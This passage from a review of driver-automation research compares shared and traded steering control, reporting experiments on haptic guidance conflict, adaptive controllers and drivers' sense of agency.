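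Neither side has much evidence about deskilling. De Winter cites research on motor learning in which physically guiding people's movements did not help them learn and sometimes hindered them. He calls it speculative to claim that sharing erodes skill less than trading does, but his own suggestion that it might erode skill more is equally speculative.

### When the driver is the one who is wrong

De Winter disagrees with Abbink most deeply about whether the driver should be in the control loop at all. He argues that people react slowly and unreliably, and that a scheme that lets them correct the automation's errors also lets them spoil its correct actions. High-speed trains and nuclear power stations keep operators out of the loop in critical situations for this reason. He also cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who asked whether a system is less automatic to exactly the degree that it is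 human-centred.

He supports the argument by citing the 1.35 million road deaths each year, most of which he attributes to human error. Petermeijer calls this use of the figure a fallacy. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so almost any crash in a car that worked as designed counts as driver error. The total does not show how many of those people automation would have saved, or how many others it would have killed.

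A little algebra shows where the two sides part. Let q be the share of critical events in which the automation is wrong. When it is right, sharing leads to a crash with probability S₁ and trading with probability T₁. When it is wrong, the probabilities are S₂ and T₂. Trading is then safer overall if

(1 − q)·(S₁ − T₁) > q·(T₂ − S₂)

Sharing is safer than trading when drivers prevent more harm by correcting faulty automation than they cause by interfering with correct automation. Suppose, for illustration, that sharing prevents 50 crashes in every 100 events in which the automation is wrong. If it causes one extra crash in every 100 events in which the automation is right, sharing is safer once the automation is wrong more than about 2% of the time. If it causes 20 extra crashes, the automation would have to be wrong more than about 29% of the time.

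De Winter and Abbink could both be right about their own examples. De Winter argues from emergency steering, where a hesitant driver can easily ruin a correct swerve and S₁ is much larger than T₁. He grants that trading leads to more collisions when the automation fails, but estimates from a simulator study that trading would cause fewer overall even if the automation steered wrongly in a quarter of emergencies. Abbink has everyday lane centring in mind, where correct automation rarely leads to a crash under either scheme. The left side is therefore close to zero, and even rare failures can determine which scheme causes fewer collisions.

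### Whether automatic emergency braking counts

Automatic emergency braking is de Winter's best example of traded control that saves lives. Abbink excludes it from the debate because it engages only at the last moment, for example when the time to collision falls below 0.8 seconds, and is useless for normal car following. Drivers don't keep a foot on the accelerator and rely on the system to brake for them, so the pitfalls of traded control hardly arise. He puts automated evasive steering in the same category.

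De Winter accuses Abbink of protecting his claim by redefining it. He compares this to how people stopped regarding chess as a test of intelligence after a computer beat the world champion. The charge is only partly fair, because Abbink's definition of shared control already required that either party could do the task alone four years before this article appeared. But that requirement defines sharing, and Abbink can't use it to decide what counts as trading. Emergency braking does trade control, and the article's joint introduction lists it as an example.

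The success of emergency braking is still little evidence on the point in dispute. Emergency braking passes control from the driver to the automation, whereas Abbink worries about control passing the other way, to a driver who has stopped paying attention. A car can also have emergency braking whether its steering control is shared or traded. Petermeijer attributes the success of emergency braking to the situation being simple: the system can detect an imminent crash fairly easily, hard braking is nearly always the best response, and doing nothing guarantees a bad outcome.

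### Petermeijer's compromise

Petermeijer extends this explanation to the whole debate, arguing that de Winter is thinking of environments that automation can handle, and Abbink of ones it can't. On a motorway, the car can detect in advance when it will reach its limits and give the driver plenty of notice, so traded control works well. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, as he describes it, ran only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h, so that it could warn the driver 10 seconds ahead. In town, nobody knows in advance how much time a driver will have to take over, so he concludes that the driver should either share the steering or keep both hands near the wheel.

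Petermeijer plots three curves of performance against the complexity of the environment. Manual driving performance peaks at moderate complexity, because drivers get drowsy on empty roads and overloaded in dense traffic. Traded control performs best in simple environments, and its performance drops steeply as complexity increases. Shared control continues to work well in moderately complex environments, but busy city centres still require manual driving. Petermeijer says the curves are hypothetical, and no data support them. He expects the curve for traded control to shift towards more complex environments as automation improves.

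The hypothesis needs a measure of complexity that does not depend on how well the automation performs. Petermeijer sometimes treats a simple environment and capable automation as the same thing. If an environment counts as complex because the automation fails there, the claim that trading works badly in complex environments is true by definition. A scene can be simple for a human and the automation can still fail in it, as when it steered into the motorcyclist on George and colleagues' quiet two-lane road.

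More reliable automation may also leave people less able to cope when it fails. Petermeijer cites this as the "lumberjack" hypothesis, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Under traded control, better automation would then fail less often but leave drivers less prepared for each failure.

### Which assumptions from 2022 still hold

In 2022, Abbink wrote that driverless cars operated only in the less congested parts of some major cities, but driverless taxis now also serve the busy centre of San Francisco. De Winter expected traded control to keep spreading and cited Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system as evidence. That forecast has held up poorly for private cars, as carmakers are now retreating from Level 3.

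Neither change refutes Abbink's conditional claim. His argument for sharing doesn't apply to the taxis, because they have no driver to call on. It does apply to Level 2 cars, and more and more of these let drivers take their hands off the wheel while remaining responsible, which is the arrangement he warned against.

### What each side predicts

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, had already argued that safety should be judged not by routine performance but by what happens when driver and automation conflict, or when the guidance is unreliable or suddenly disappears. The two positions lead to different expectations in such cases. Abbink and de Winter say little about felt control itself, so the last row shows what their arguments imply about it.

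| Situation | If Abbink is right | If de Winter is right |
|---|---|---|
| Automation steers towards a hazard | Drivers who share respond sooner and keep a larger time to collision | Some drivers who share still crash, because they must steer against the guidance |
| Automation stops without warning | Drivers who share recover quickly, because they never stopped steering | Drivers who share may not notice, because the torque was too weak to feel |
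| Automation is right and the driver is wrong | Guidance helps the driver to correct the mistake | Sharing causes more crashes than trading |
| Driver rejects a lane change | Driver corrects the car, and later conflicts become rarer | Conflicts continue, and drivers switch the system off |
| Driver rates felt control | Ratings stay high under sharing, because the driver can always prevail | Ratings fall as steering conflict rises |

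A fair comparison has to use the same automation under both schemes, as de Winter and colleagues recommend, and include situations that exceed its abilities. George and colleagues designed their experiment this way. They had drivers rate how much in control they felt, as well as the statement "I felt that the automated vehicle understood my intentions during the driving task". A driver might feel less in control because pushing against the wheel takes effort or because the car seems to be steering somewhere else, and the second rating helps to separate these reasons.

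Testing Abbink's claims about skill and learning would take far longer than a simulator session. De Winter points out that an experiment on deskilling needs one group that agrees to give up the automation for an extended period while another keeps using it, and few researchers have managed to arrange that.

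## Experiments on steering conflict and mismatched intent

A driver and a haptic controller can push against each other through a whole bend even though both are keeping the car in its lane. Better tuning removes much of this conflict. Conflict over a manoeuvre, such as when the driver wants to overtake while the controller holds the lane, is harder to remove because the controller needs some measure of the driver's intent and a rule for when to give way.

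### Conflict between two good paths

The designer's choice of reference path strongly affects how often the driver's and the automation's torques oppose each other. In *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, 2018), 14 people drove a simulated road at 24 metres per second with several kinds of guidance. On straight stretches, driver and automation opposed each other 68% of the time, because the guidance steered towards the exact middle of the lane and even a small deviation counted as conflict. In bends on the wider parts of the road, they opposed each other 16% of the time. Zwaan took the reference path for these bends from a driver model that Scholtens and colleagues had fitted to tighter bends, and the path cut the corners more sharply than his drivers did.

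*Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control* (Ghys, 2020) compared drivers who had the most common cornering style with drivers who cut corners in the most efficient way. Each group drove with guidance along four paths: the centre line, the driver's own usual path, their group's average path and the other group's average path. The driver's own path produced the least conflict for everyone. Some drivers also adapted to their own group's average path and had little conflict with it. Drivers did not favour the paths that needed less steering or were dynamically safer.

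Two drivers can also take the same line but start turning at different moments. Huijsing found that even with strong, well-accepted guidance, some conflict remained as drivers entered and left bends. She suggests that the reference path include each driver's prepositioning, the small movement across the lane before a bend.

Gómez Mena (2024), in *Adaptive Haptic Shared Control for Vehicle Steering*, tried to match the timing automatically with a controller that estimated how far ahead each of 16 drivers was looking and adjusted its guidance to suit. The look-ahead time it settled on averaged 0.46 seconds in poor visibility and 1.01 seconds in good visibility. At the speed in Zwaan's experiment, that difference is 13 metres of road.

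When visibility dropped during a run, half the drivers followed the guidance, so the adaptive controller kept its settings for good visibility. Because the guidance affects how drivers steer, a controller that learns from their steering is partly learning from its own influence. Adaptive guidance caused less conflict than fixed guidance tuned for poor visibility, and drivers preferred it, but it ranked below fixed guidance tuned for good visibility.

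### What better tuning achieves

Scholtens and colleagues compared their Four Design Choices controller with its centre-line predecessor and with manual driving. Sixteen drivers aged 23 to 28 drove at a steady 24 metres per second through five left and five right bends with a 300-metre radius.

The new controller reduced the occurrence of conflict by a factor of 2.3 and the driver's torque by a factor of 3.2 compared with the old one. It also reduced the driver's torque by a factor of 2.8 compared with manual driving. In right-hand bends, drivers worked harder with the old controller than with no assistance.

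The two controllers differed in both path and feedforward. Scholtens and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the feedforward, because the feedback torques were about equally large under both controllers. But feedforward, like the pull of the tyres, can hide a disagreement between driver and controller. It pushes the wheel into the bend, as the driver does, and can outweigh a feedback torque that pushes outwards. The driver still benefits, because the hands feel only the total torque.

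Accurately copying the average driver's path was also not enough to prevent conflict. The reference path fitted right-hand bends better than left-hand ones, yet right-hand bends produced more conflict. Scholtens and colleagues suggest that the left-hand path, though less accurate, erred in the direction drivers wanted to cut the bend. Guidance that agreed with their first movement may have made them willing to follow it for the rest of the bend.

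In an experiment presented in 2025, Huijsing and colleagues varied only the feedforward. Torque conflict was 70% lower at the highest of six support levels than at the lowest, and steering effort at the highest level was 81% lower than in manual driving (baselines from Huijsing's thesis, on which the paper is based). Acceptance rose with the level of haptic support up to a value of 1. Huijsing's unit for effort is torque squared multiplied by time, so an 81% drop corresponds to roughly 56% less torque if torque fell by the same proportion throughout. That is close to the 64% reduction from manual driving in Scholtens and colleagues' experiment. Ghys found up to 87% less conflict when she raised the feedforward gain from 0.5 to 0.92, and drivers consistently rated the higher setting better.

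Reducing conflict does not always improve drivers' ratings. In Scholtens and colleagues' study, drivers rated the new controller no more useful or satisfying than the old one, even though it greatly reduced conflict. Acceptance ratings also don't measure whether drivers felt that the car understood their intentions, which George and colleagues measured separately.

At a support level of 1, the guidance supplies all the torque needed to follow the reference path, so the car would nearly steer itself through the bend. Zwaan set his controller to 80% to keep drivers steering, but Huijsing and colleagues' drivers were happiest at the level that required the least steering from them. This complicates Abbink's argument that sharing control keeps drivers involved, because the tuning that best removes conflict also removes much of the steering that is supposed to keep them ready for an error.

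### Guidance that gives way to a lane change

Any reference path that stays within the lane will conflict with the intent of a driver who wants to leave it. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises a 2010 experiment by Tsoi, Mulder and Abbink in which lane-keeping guidance increased the torque drivers needed at the start of a lane change, but they still felt comfortable and in control. The controller inferred a lane change from the time left before the car crossed the lane marking, then guided the car along a smooth curve into the next lane.

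In *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015) tried to infer the driver's intention from steering conflict. Their controller multiplies the driver's torque and the automation's torque separately by the car's sideways speed, then averages each result over a short period. A positive value means that the torque is in the direction the car is moving, and a negative value means that it opposes the movement. Suppose the car is moving left at 0.5 metres per second while the driver applies 1 newton metre to the left and the motor applies 0.4 to the right. The driver's value is +0.5 and the automation's is −0.2, so the driver is overcoming the automation's resistance.

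| Driver's torque | Automation's torque | How the controller classifies it | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's sideways movement | With it | Driver leads and automation agrees | Full strength |
| With it | Against it | Driver leads against the automation | Weakens |
| Against it | With it | Automation leads | Full strength |
| Against it | Against it | Neither is actively steering | Full strength |

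When the driver steers against the automation, the guidance weakens smoothly. Once it drops to 30% of its normal strength, the controller switches its target to the next lane, and the guidance builds up again to support the driver's steering.

Nishimura and colleagues tested the new controller on a straight simulated road at a fixed 60 km/h. In each of two scenarios, five men aged 22 or 23 overtook slower cars without assistance, with the new controller, and with a controller that switched lanes when the car was 1.5 seconds from the lane marking. Between lane changes, the new controller reduced the typical distance from the lane centre from 0.35 to 0.22 metres in one scenario and from 0.34 to 0.19 metres in the other. Its torque also changed more smoothly during lane changes than the other controller's did.

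The new controller did not reduce the effort of steering through the lane change. When drivers overtook a group of three cars, their peak torque averaged 2.3 newton metres with it and 1.8 without assistance. Nobody drove with ordinary guidance that kept pulling towards the old lane, so the experiment cannot show how much conflict the controller prevented by yielding.

The controller's rule for detecting lane changes creates two safety risks. It treats a strong enough swerve as a lane change and moves its target 3 metres sideways, even if the driver only wants to avoid an obstacle and return to the same lane at once. It also does not check that the next lane is empty.

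The controller can also fail to yield when yielding is most urgent. If faulty automation is steering the car towards a motorcyclist and the driver pushes back, the automation's torque acts in the direction of the car's sideways movement while the driver's opposes it. The controller therefore classifies the automation as leading and keeps its full strength. It starts to yield only after the driver has overpowered it and reversed that movement. Nishimura and colleagues acknowledge that their sensor cannot distinguish a driver who is resisting from one whose hands are simply following the wheel, because that would require measuring muscle torque.

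### Stiffness that depends on the lane edge

Zwaan's controller adjusts the steering wheel's stiffness according to the time to lane crossing, the time until the car would leave its lane, without trying to infer what the driver wants. It estimates this time from the car's speed, position and heading, the road's width and curvature, and some uncertainty about how the car will turn. Above two seconds, the wheel keeps its normal stiffness of 0.0085 newton metres per degree. Below two seconds, the stiffness rises smoothly to three times this value at the lane edge. Zwaan chose two seconds because drivers on a straight road typically correct their course at about 1.3 seconds, so most would regard a two-second margin as good enough.

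One version stiffened the wheel in both directions, while another stiffened it only when the driver steered towards the nearby lane edge. The 14 drivers tried both, along with constant low stiffness, constant high stiffness and manual driving. The lane width alternated between 3.6 and 2.2 metres.

On straights and in wide bends, both adaptive versions produced smaller opposing torques than constant high stiffness. In wide bends, drivers were in conflict with the constant high-stiffness controller 30% of the time, and with the others about 11% of the time. But constant low stiffness reduced conflict just as well as the adaptive versions. The adaptive wheel was hardly ever stiff on the wide road, averaging about 0.0087 newton metres per degree, so in practice it behaved like the low-stiffness controller.

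The adaptation made more difference on the narrow road, where drivers reversed the wheel less often with it than with constant low stiffness, which suggests they made fewer small corrections. Safety margins hardly differed between the controllers, except that in narrow bends the controller that stiffened in both directions gave better margins than constant low stiffness. Drivers' ratings did not differ reliably between the four controllers.

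Like Izadi and Ghasemi's proposal, this design could stiffen the wheel against a driver who was right, such as one crossing the marking to avoid a motorcyclist. Zwaan anticipated this and capped the stiffness so that the driver could always overpower it. If the driver held the wheel 20 degrees from the automation's angle, the resisting torque would rise from 0.17 to 0.51 newton metres, which is still easy to overcome. Zwaan suggests trying a larger cap, but that would make wrongly resisting the driver more serious. His experiment had no other traffic, so no driver had a reason to leave the lane.

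### Authority set by forearm muscles

Drivers tense their arms when they want more control, and sensors on the skin can pick up the muscles' electrical activity. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, used an armband on the driver's dominant forearm to set the strength of the guidance. With s as muscle activity divided by the driver's maximum, they tried two opposite rules for the gain G:

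G = 1 − s (guidance weakens as the driver grips harder)

G = s (guidance strengthens as the driver grips harder)

Ten men aged 20 to 25 steered through a double lane change at 50 km/h. Each drove it five times with each of the two rules, with each of two fixed gains (1 and 0.5), and without guidance. The rule that weakened guidance worked better. With this rule, drivers were on average 0.28 metres from the lane centre at the end of the first lane change, compared with 0.41 metres with the opposite rule and 0.44 metres without guidance. Their typical torque was 0.66 newton metres, compared with 1.10 without guidance.

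This result is weaker evidence for adaptation than it seems. Muscle activity averaged about 8% of the maximum, which implies a gain of about 0.92, nearly the same as the strong fixed guidance. Lane position and driver torque did not differ reliably between the two. The adaptive rule did reduce the largest wheel angle in one direction from 47 to 38 degrees, which suggests that drivers overshot less. Grip hardly changed between conditions, although the design depends on drivers using it to adjust the guidance.

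The follow-up, *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control* (Wang, Suga and colleagues, 2021), has the same difficulty. It tested 18 drivers on the same manoeuvre, either attentive or distracted by a running mental-arithmetic task. Distracted drivers finished the first lane change 0.43 metres from the lane centre without guidance, 0.36 with fixed guidance and 0.32 with adaptive guidance. These drivers also preferred the adaptive guidance. The fixed gain was 0.25, while muscle activity of about 7% put the adaptive gain at about 0.93. The adaptive guidance was therefore nearly four times as strong, and strength alone could explain its advantage.

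Grip is also an ambiguous signal. A driver may tense up out of surprise, or to help the automation round a sharp bend, and would then lose assistance they wanted. In the 2021 experiment, distracted drivers gripped the wheel less firmly with fixed guidance than with adaptive guidance, which Wang and colleagues interpret as ceding control to the fixed guidance. A controller that treats a loose grip as consent would steer most forcefully when the driver was paying least attention. That helps if the automation is right, as it always was in these experiments, where the guidance followed the same double lane change the drivers had to make. Neither experiment tested a real disagreement about the manoeuvre.

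### Nuisance conflict and informative conflict

Some conflict is only a nuisance, such as when the wheel resists the driver over a few centimetres of lane position that don't matter. Other conflict is informative, because it can alert the driver to a car in the blind spot or to the automation being about to steer somewhere dangerous. Both kinds produce opposing torques, so researchers cannot distinguish them from a conflict score.

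Drivers can learn only a little from steering torque. For *Exploring shared control in automated driving* (2016), researchers linked a gaming wheel to the steering wheel of a full-car simulator. One participant played the automation while another drove, and the two received different information about the road. Drivers could recognise a simple intention such as a lane change, but not subtler messages such as whether the automation was available. They mostly took unannounced torque for a malfunction. A driver who feels torque meant to warn of a hidden car might therefore override a correct action by the automation.

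Nuisance conflict makes this worse. Suppose guidance pushes against the driver ten times an hour for trivial reasons and once in 100 hours because of a real hazard. Only one push in 1,001 is then a warning. Scholtens and colleagues reduced conflict by a factor of 2.3, but cutting the trivial pushes by that much would still leave only one warning in about 436 pushes. Good tuning helps, but warnings also have to feel different from routine guidance.

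Minimising conflict alone could produce a useless or dangerous system. The conflict value is zero when the motor does nothing, and also when it copies the driver's every move, including a drift out of the lane. It is also zero when the driver applies no torque, so a car that carried an inattentive driver into the motorcyclist would record no conflict. Zwaan's ratings are further evidence against treating conflict as a simple measure of quality. His stiff controller caused the most conflict, yet it was one of only two that drivers rated significantly more useful than manual driving.

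How the guidance should respond to a disagreement depends on whether the driver or the automation has detected the hazard. In Nishimura and colleagues' experiment, drivers could see the slow cars ahead but the lane-keeping controller did not account for them, so it was right for the guidance to yield. If the driver instead began to move into a lane where only the automation had detected a car, the same rule would weaken the guidance and then help the driver complete the manoeuvre. A sensible compromise would be for the guidance to yield by default and resist firmly only when the automation has detected a specific hazard. The driver would still need to be able to overpower the guidance, because the detection could be false.

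Labrujere, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Complementing Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback*, added two kinds of visual information to haptic guidance during overtaking, to make drivers more willing to accept and follow it. If a display showed a car hidden from the driver, the driver could see why the wheel was pushing and would not have to guess whether the automation had failed.

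## Experiments on the sense of agency in assisted driving

A conflict score compares two torques, but whether drivers feel that they are steering the car also depends on what they expected the car to do and whom they credit with the result. Psychologists have studied this feeling mainly in laboratory tasks. Few have measured it in driving, and even fewer with a steering wheel that applies torque of its own.

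### Prediction first, inference afterwards

The most influential explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the person will see and feel as a result. It then compares the prediction with the actual feedback. A match produces a sense of agency, and a mismatch weakens it. A driver who turns the wheel left, for instance, expects to feel a certain resistance and see the road ahead move in a certain way.

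The model works well for people's own bodies but less well for outside events, because people can feel agency over movements they did not make. A second process therefore seems to use available clues to infer who caused the outcome. In their 2019 review, Wen and colleagues regard success as a particularly important clue. People who reach their goal report a strong sense of agency even when the movement was not quite what they had predicted.

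Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, describe a theory that combines the two processes, in which each has more influence on the sense of agency when it is more reliable. A tanker responds so slowly that its helmsman can hardly predict the effect of turning the wheel, so the outcome should have more influence. A car responds almost at once, so a mismatch between prediction and feedback should have more influence on its driver's sense of agency.

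If the automation turns the wheel into a bend just as the driver does, the wheel feels lighter than usual, but the car goes where the driver intended, and the sense of agency should stay high. If the driver's hands are off the wheel, as they can be under traded control, there is no hand movement to predict, and any sense of agency has to come from inference.

If the automation steers into a bend half a second after the driver does, the driver first feels resistance and then gets help that is no longer needed. According to Wen and colleagues, ratings of agency fall steadily as feedback is delayed longer, even when people know that their action caused the feedback. Automation that follows a good path but steers too late could therefore make drivers feel less in control.

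When the wheel moves against the driver's hands, the feedback contradicts the driver's prediction and the car heads in an unintended direction, so the sense of agency should drop sharply. But a driver who overpowers the automation and avoids the motorcyclist has still reached the goal. The theory does not predict how much agency that driver will report, because success should raise it and the mismatch should lower it.

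### Ratings, attenuation and binding

The simplest way to measure agency is to ask people how much control they felt they had. Drivers cannot easily answer while driving, so they usually have to judge a whole run afterwards. Wen and colleagues point out that ratings can also be biased, because people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt the same in all of them. Any driver would notice the difference between a wheel that keeps pushing and one that yields, so some of the difference in their ratings may come from this bias.

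Sensory attenuation is an indirect measure of the sense of agency. People experience a touch, sound or sight that they produce themselves as weaker than an identical one from elsewhere, which is why they cannot tickle themselves. Researchers ask participants to compare the intensity of the two. The effect weakens when the feedback comes late, but delays beyond 200 milliseconds make no further difference, so the measure cannot distinguish a slightly late response from a very late one. Its results also often differ from people's own ratings of their agency.

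Intentional binding is the felt shortening of the interval between an action and its effect. In the original procedure, participants watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds. They press a key, hear a tone 250 milliseconds later and report where the hand was at one of the two events. In separate trials, they time either a key press that causes no tone or a tone they did not cause. If, hypothetically, causing the tone made the press seem 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier, the interval would feel like 190 milliseconds instead of 250. Many later experiments ask participants to estimate the interval directly.

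Intentional binding avoids some of the bias in ratings, but it is noisy and needs many trials. It also needs a delay between action and effect, and adding one to a car's steering would make the car harder to drive.

A more basic doubt is that binding may reflect a belief about causes, which is only part of feeling in control. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) cites an experiment in which people only watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a button. The interval still felt shorter, although they had not acted. The paper also cites studies which found that binding grows with the probability that one event caused the other.

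Brain recordings could be used to study the sense of agency without interrupting the driver. Wen and colleagues describe several electrical signals that change with agency, including a weaker response about a tenth of a second after an event the person caused. Attention and other mental processes can also change these signals, so a driver's recordings would be hard to interpret.

### An autopilot with four settings

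The experiment that later work on automation and agency most often starts from took place in a flight simulator. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, recruited 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular expertise in flying. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, someone had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The four settings divided these steps differently:

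- The participant did all three.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
- The computer chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the participant watched.

After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated this delay on every trial. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

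Each step that the computer took over made the delay seem longer and lowered the ratings. The effects were large, with a partial eta squared (the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside) of 0.69 for the time estimates and 0.79 for the ratings.

Participants pressed the same button in the first three settings, but the delay felt shorter when they had also chosen and set the heading. This suggests that both deciding what to do and doing it contribute to agency. If the same is true in a car, a driver who steers along a path that the automation chose may feel less agency than one who chose the path, even without a steering conflict.

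Berberian and colleagues also found that people's time estimates correlated strongly with their ratings, at −0.84 on average. They take this as support for binding as a measure of agency. But each person's correlation was calculated from only four points, one per setting, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across so few points.

The result may not carry over to steering. The automation setting had no reliable effect on the time estimates at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds, and a car responds to the wheel much sooner than that. The participants and the computer also performed separate steps in turn and never pushed on the same control at the same time.

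### Deciders and followers

Research on pairs of people comes closer to shared steering. When two people act together, neither knows the other's intentions or movements in advance, so each has difficulty telling who caused what. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which one partner decided what the pair would do and the other followed. Both reported a strong sense of agency when they had the same intention. When their intentions conflicted, the follower's sense of agency dropped while the decider's stayed high.

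*Turning on the we-mode*, a 2025 review of joint action, similarly reports that people who initiate a joint action feel more agency than those who follow.

A driver follows when they give in to guidance that cuts a bend too sharply, and decides when they push the wheel back and get the path they intended. If drivers respond to automation as they do to people, steering conflict should lower their sense of agency most when the automation prevails. An average conflict score over a whole run would not show this, because it does not separate conflicts in which the driver prevailed from those in which the automation did.

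Sharing control can reduce the sense of agency even without conflict. In another experiment in the 2019 review, people used joysticks to keep a cursor on a moving target and felt less agency with a partner than alone. But predictable help from a cooperative partner increased their sense of agency, even when the cursor's movement did not correlate with their own joystick movements.

Prior experience also affects the sense of agency. Participants who learned a skill alone and then shared control reported no change in agency, while those who began by sharing control reported a large increase when they later worked alone. Performance was similar in both cases. Drivers who have always had lane centring might therefore rate a shared wheel differently from drivers who learned without it, and an experiment that starts everyone with manual driving could not detect this difference.

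In Woolford and Suzuki's own experiment, two people sat on either side of a screen, each holding a motorised arm. A shared cursor stayed midway between the arms' positions, and each arm pulled its user towards the cursor with a force that grew with the distance. This is close to haptic shared control in which driver and automation are equally stiff. The pair had to steer the cursor to a virtual button and press it, and a tone sounded 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. Participants also did the task alone and with a computer partner.

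Binding did not differ reliably between the three conditions. In the human pairs, people who reported more agency also showed stronger binding, and the differences corresponded to leader and follower roles in their movements. Reported agency and binding had no comparable link when the partner was a computer. In research on cars, where the partner is always a computer, binding scores might therefore not reflect how much agency drivers feel.

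### Braking that matches the driver's intention

Wen and colleagues concluded from the research on pairs that assistance should preserve agency if it does what the driver already wants. In an earlier simulator experiment by the same Tokyo group, however, a system that intervened in the steering only when the car was leaving the road still lowered drivers' sense of agency by 0.60 standard deviations compared with manual driving.

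In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) tested the idea with braking. Nineteen men with an average age of 22 drove at about 60 km/h in a simulator. Another car overtook them, cut in 30 metres ahead and instantly slowed to either 28.8 or 46.8 km/h. Oncoming traffic blocked the other lane, so drivers had to brake.

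In half of the 40 trials, the car began to brake by itself 100 milliseconds after the other car slowed. Drivers in pilot tests had needed about 700 milliseconds to reach the pedal. The researchers did not tell participants about the assistance. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they felt they had over the speed and how well they had driven.

| Measure | Effect of the assistance | p | Partial eta squared |
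|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control over speed | No reliable difference | 0.888 | 0.001 |
| Drivers' rating of their own driving | Higher with assistance | 0.026 | 0.247 |
| Steadiness of speed after braking | Better with assistance | under 0.001 | 0.503 |
| Steadiness of distance after braking | No reliable difference | 0.122 | 0.128 |

Average ratings of control were above 5.1 in every condition. The timing suggests that this was because drivers pressed the brake and found the car slowing down as they intended, even though the automation had done nearly all of the braking. When the other car slowed to 46.8 km/h, the automatic brakes needed about 0.7 seconds to match its speed, so they finished at roughly 0.8 seconds, just after a typical driver's foot had reached the pedal.

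With 19 drivers, a real drop in agency of up to about half a standard deviation could have gone undetected. The drop in the earlier steering experiment was only slightly larger.

The drivers may also not have noticed the assistance. Wen and colleagues reply that the drivers must have felt some difference, since they rated their driving higher with it. But they could have noticed that the car slowed more smoothly without suspecting that it was braking for them. A driver with both hands on a motorised wheel would be much less likely to miss the automation.

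Wen and colleagues did not test assistance that opposed the driver, because they considered it well established that feedback against a person's intention lowers agency. Their result supports matching assistance to the driver's intention, but it cannot show how quickly agency falls when the match is imperfect, as it usually is when the driver and the automation share the wheel.

### Forces on the hand

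*Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest laboratory test of such a mismatch. In the experiment, 22 young adults moved a motorised handle to one of three targets. The motor pushed the hand towards the correct target, pushed it towards a wrong one or did nothing. The push lasted 300 milliseconds and peaked at 10 newtons. Applied at the rim of a 40 cm steering wheel, that force would produce a torque of 2 newton metres, ten times the torque at which George and colleagues' traded automation gave way.

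A cursor on a screen showed the movement after a delay, and participants estimated the delay on each of 405 trials. After each block, they also rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I were controlling the movement of the cursor".

| Force on the hand | Agency rating (0 to 1) | Average underestimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 56 ms |
| Towards the correct target | 0.68 | 78 ms |
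| Towards a wrong target | 0.56 | 47 ms |

Endo and colleagues emphasise that people felt more agency with correct assistance than with wrong assistance, even though they contributed slightly less to the movement when the assistance was correct. This difference in agency ratings just missed statistical significance. Ratings were highest with no force, and only the difference between no force and wrong assistance was reliable. Binding was strongest with correct assistance, but the type of force had no reliable overall effect on it. The effect of force type depended on the delay, and the pattern disappeared at 700 milliseconds.

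The ratings therefore suggest a stronger sense of agency when the hand moves freely than when it is guided, while the binding results hint at the opposite. Designers can learn little from either measure about sustained torque. A 300-millisecond push ends before a person can do much about it, but a driver avoiding a motorcyclist under haptic shared control may have to resist the torque for several seconds.

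A study at Delft University of Technology, *Impact of control authority on the drivers' perceived responsibility*, used haptic shared steering. It varied the level of haptic authority (the wheel's stiffness), and drivers reported who they thought was responsible for the outcome when the automation made a mistake. Up to a point, drivers felt less responsible and held the automation more responsible as authority shifted towards the car.

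Responsibility and agency are related, since people who feel they did not cause an event are less likely to accept blame for it. But the drivers' answers may have been a fair judgment of the situation rather than a lapse in their sense of agency. A stiffer wheel is harder to override, so a driver who fails to correct it had less control. Still, a Level 2 driver's legal responsibility does not shrink as the wheel gets stiffer. The study varied authority within shared control, so it cannot show whether drivers would feel more responsible under traded control.

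### When good performance feels like control

If success strengthens the sense of agency, automation could make people feel in control by improving their performance. In a computer game that Wen and colleagues describe in the 2019 review, players used two keys to move a dot to a goal while the computer ignored their wrong key presses. When a delayed response made the game hard, players felt more in control with this help than when the computer executed every key press. Another laboratory found the same effect in players who knew about the assistance.

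Ueda and colleagues measured how far this can go. Two groups of 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. Without telling them, the computer reduced their tracking error by a fixed percentage, or increased it in two obstructive conditions. With a as the level of automation, the cursor appeared at:

cursor = a·target + (1 − a)·joystick

After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had over the cursor and how well they had performed. The table also shows what a 10 cm error would become with the joystick.

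| Level of automation | Error on the screen | Felt control compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | 16.6 cm | Lower |
| −33% | 13.3 cm | No reliable difference |
| 33% | 6.7 cm | Higher |
| 66% | 3.4 cm | No reliable difference |
| 80% | 2 cm | No reliable difference |
| 85% | 1.5 cm | No reliable difference |
| 90% | 1 cm | No reliable difference |
| 95% | 0.5 cm | Lower |
| 100% | 0 | Lower |

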